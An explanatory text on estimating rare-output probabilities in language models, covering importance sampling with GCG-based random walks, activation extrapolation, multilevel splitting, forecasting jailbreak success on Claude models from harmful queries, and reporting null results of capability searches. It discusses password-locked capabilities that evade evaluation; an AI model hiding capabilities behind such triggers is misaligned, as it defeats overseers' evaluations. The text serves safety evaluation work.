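Importance sampling makes a biased search usable as a sample by keeping track of the bias. Suppose a model writes a rare word only when the input starts with "copper", which happens once in a million inputs. The evaluator samples from a different distribution, in which half of the inputs start with "copper". Half of the samples then produce the word, but each counts for only 10<sup>−6</sup>/0.5, or 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. The average over all samples is one in a million, the correct answer. In general,

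P(behaviour) = average of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *B*(*x*)

where the samples come from the new distribution *q*, *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* under the original distribution, and *B*(*x*) is 1 if the input produces the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token as the most likely next one. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words and tokens of Python code, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They tested the methods on target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could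 use only about 65,000 samples, so random sampling would usually not have produced the target even once.

One of the two methods tried for choosing *q* uses gradients to find which tokens tend to raise the model's score for the target, and makes those tokens more likely at each position. It still treats the positions as independent, so it can miss cases where two tokens matter only in combination.

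The other is a random walk based on GCG. At each step it picks a position at random and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token. A rule called Metropolis–Hastings then decides whether to accept the proposal. In the long run, this makes the walk visit each input with a frequency proportional to

*p*(*x*) × exp(*M*(*x*) / *T*)

where *M*(*x*) is the model's score for the target token and *T* is a temperature that controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. Because these frequencies are known up to a constant that the samples can estimate, the evaluator can correct for them. Ordinary GCG has no such rule, so there is no way to correct its candidates afterwards.

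### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling still depends on finding inputs that produce the behaviour. If none of its samples does, every term in the average is zero, so the estimate is zero.

Activation extrapolation avoids this by estimating how often the activations would be extreme enough to produce the behaviour. This is similar to estimating the risk of a flood that happens only when a very high tide meets a very strong storm surge. With records for 1,000 days, pairing every tide with every surge gives a million imaginary days, and some may have floods even if none of the real days did. The estimate is reliable only if tides and surges are independent.

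Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the model's output for 65,536 random inputs and split each activation into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. They paired every part with every remainder to get about 4.3 billion artificial activations, then calculated what share would produce the target token.

The table gives the average error of each method, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An error of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate that is nearly 4 times too low or 11 times too high.

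| Layers in the model | Same guess for every token | Activation extrapolation | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version had the advantage on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Activation extrapolation beat a constant guess but did worse than importance sampling. Many more samples did not close the gap, which suggests its independence assumption was wrong.

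These figures make the methods look better than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know. They made the adjustment because many of the estimates were zero, and the error measure is undefined at zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests with an error measure that allows zeros. For the rarest targets, both versions of importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the target and returned exactly zero. All of these zeros were wrong, because each target had appeared several times among the 4.3 billion random inputs. An evaluator who treated a zero as proof of absence would have ruled out behaviours that do occur.

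Wu and Hilton also describe a case where an output's probability is easy to estimate even though searching for an input that produces it is infeasible. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but if the outputs behave as if random, each string has a probability of about 2<sup>−256</sup>. The search fails because the function is hard to reverse, so the failure itself doesn't show that the output is rare.

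### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu propose another way to estimate the probability of rare events from activations, called multilevel splitting. It breaks an event that is too rare to observe into a series of common steps. The score is the target token's margin over its strongest competitor. This margin is usually far below zero, and the event happens when it reaches zero.

1. Start with 2,000 activations from random inputs and calculate the margin for each.
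2. Set a threshold that about 40% of them pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
5. Repeat with a higher threshold until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage. If 40% survive each of 20 stages, the probability is 0.4<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 90 million. The method does not require observing an event that rare directly, because each stage only requires measuring a share of about 40%.

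On an error measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting averaged 28 on the four-layer model, compared with 47 for activation extrapolation and 380 and 707 for the two kinds of importance sampling. Splitting also did best on the one-layer model and was about level with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the measure penalised underestimates more heavily, activation extrapolation did best, because its estimates tend to be too high. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a dangerous behaviour might prefer activation extrapolation.

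Splitting depends on a formula for how the activations are distributed, and this formula determines where the random steps can go. Parulekar and Liu used one that allows more extreme values than the normal distribution. With a normal distribution instead, 11 of 12 estimates for hexadecimal strings were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one of 12 under their usual formula.

Repeating the method doesn't reveal this problem. Over five runs, the estimates for a given token were nearly the same, even when they were far from the true value.

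The steps can also reach activations that no real text produces, as happens with steering vectors. Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not certified bounds and that nobody has tested the method on models of modern size. Like Wu and Hilton, they studied only single-token outputs and inputs with independent tokens. Behaviors such as translating French words or carrying out a task with many steps would be much harder to study this way.

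### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues studied larger models and more natural queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour, rather than recording only whether the query worked. This measure distinguishes a query that would succeed once in 1,000 attempts from one that would succeed once in a billion, even if both fail on the first attempt.

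Their forecast uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as the worst flood in a century. They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). If *ψ<sub>n</sub>* is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, then for many distributions

ln(1/*n*) ≈ *aψ<sub>n</sub>* + *b*

when *n* is large. They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to a larger number of queries.

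For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The value of −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The formula implies it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The top query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the top query in 100,000 about 1.7%.

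Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries that asked for harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

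They also forecast how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a threshold, such as 50%, when almost none in the small test did. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average. The total risk can be high even if no query exceeds the threshold. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

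The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This might be roughly true of ordinary users, but people trying to misuse a model change their queries when they fail. The forecasts also rely on ten data points, and the largest set of queries was at most 1,000 times the size of the test.

The forecast also fails when a capability has a narrow trigger. If a model translates French only after a password, and no test query contains the password, the elicitation probabilities will all come from the model's locked behaviour. A straight line fitted to the highest probabilities can't predict the jump when somebody types the password.

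Jones and colleagues compare their forecasting method with optimising a prompt directly. An optimiser can miss behaviours, and it can also find inputs so unusual that they would never come up in practice. Forecasting can fail when the future doesn't resemble the test. Because the two methods rely on different assumptions, it makes sense to use both.

### What to report after a failed search

A useful report of a null result gives readers enough detail to judge which of these claims the evidence supports. The table uses invented figures to show what an evaluator might write about a search for a prefix that makes a model translate French.

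| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Space | Ten tokens from the full vocabulary, placed before a French word |
| Objective | Average negative log-probability of one reference translation, over 200 words |
| Starts | 20 runs, each from different random tokens |
| Budget | 500 steps per run and 512 candidates per step, or 5.12 million candidates in all |
| Known-answer score | Working prefixes found for 17 of 20 tasks that the model can do, with the same starts and budget for each |
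| Distribution | No correct translations with 3,000 instructions chosen at random from past user requests |

By the rule of three, the 3,000 random instructions show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of such instructions make the model translate. The rule doesn't apply to the 5.12 million candidates, because their number measures only search effort.

The report should give the known-answer score as a count rather than a percentage. A score of 17 out of 20 suggests that the search succeeds 85% of the time, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. If the evaluator thought beforehand that the capability was as likely to be present as absent, the null result lowers its probability to between 3% and 27%. Even after 20 successes out of 20, the search could miss up to 14% of capabilities like those in the test, which would leave a 12% chance that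 this one is present.

The evaluator should also report the best prompt the search found and its accuracy on new words, since this shows the least the model can do. If they tried all 100,000 one-token prefixes, they can state that none of them works. For ten-token prefixes, they can write "we found no prefix that makes the model translate French", but not "no prefix makes the model translate French".
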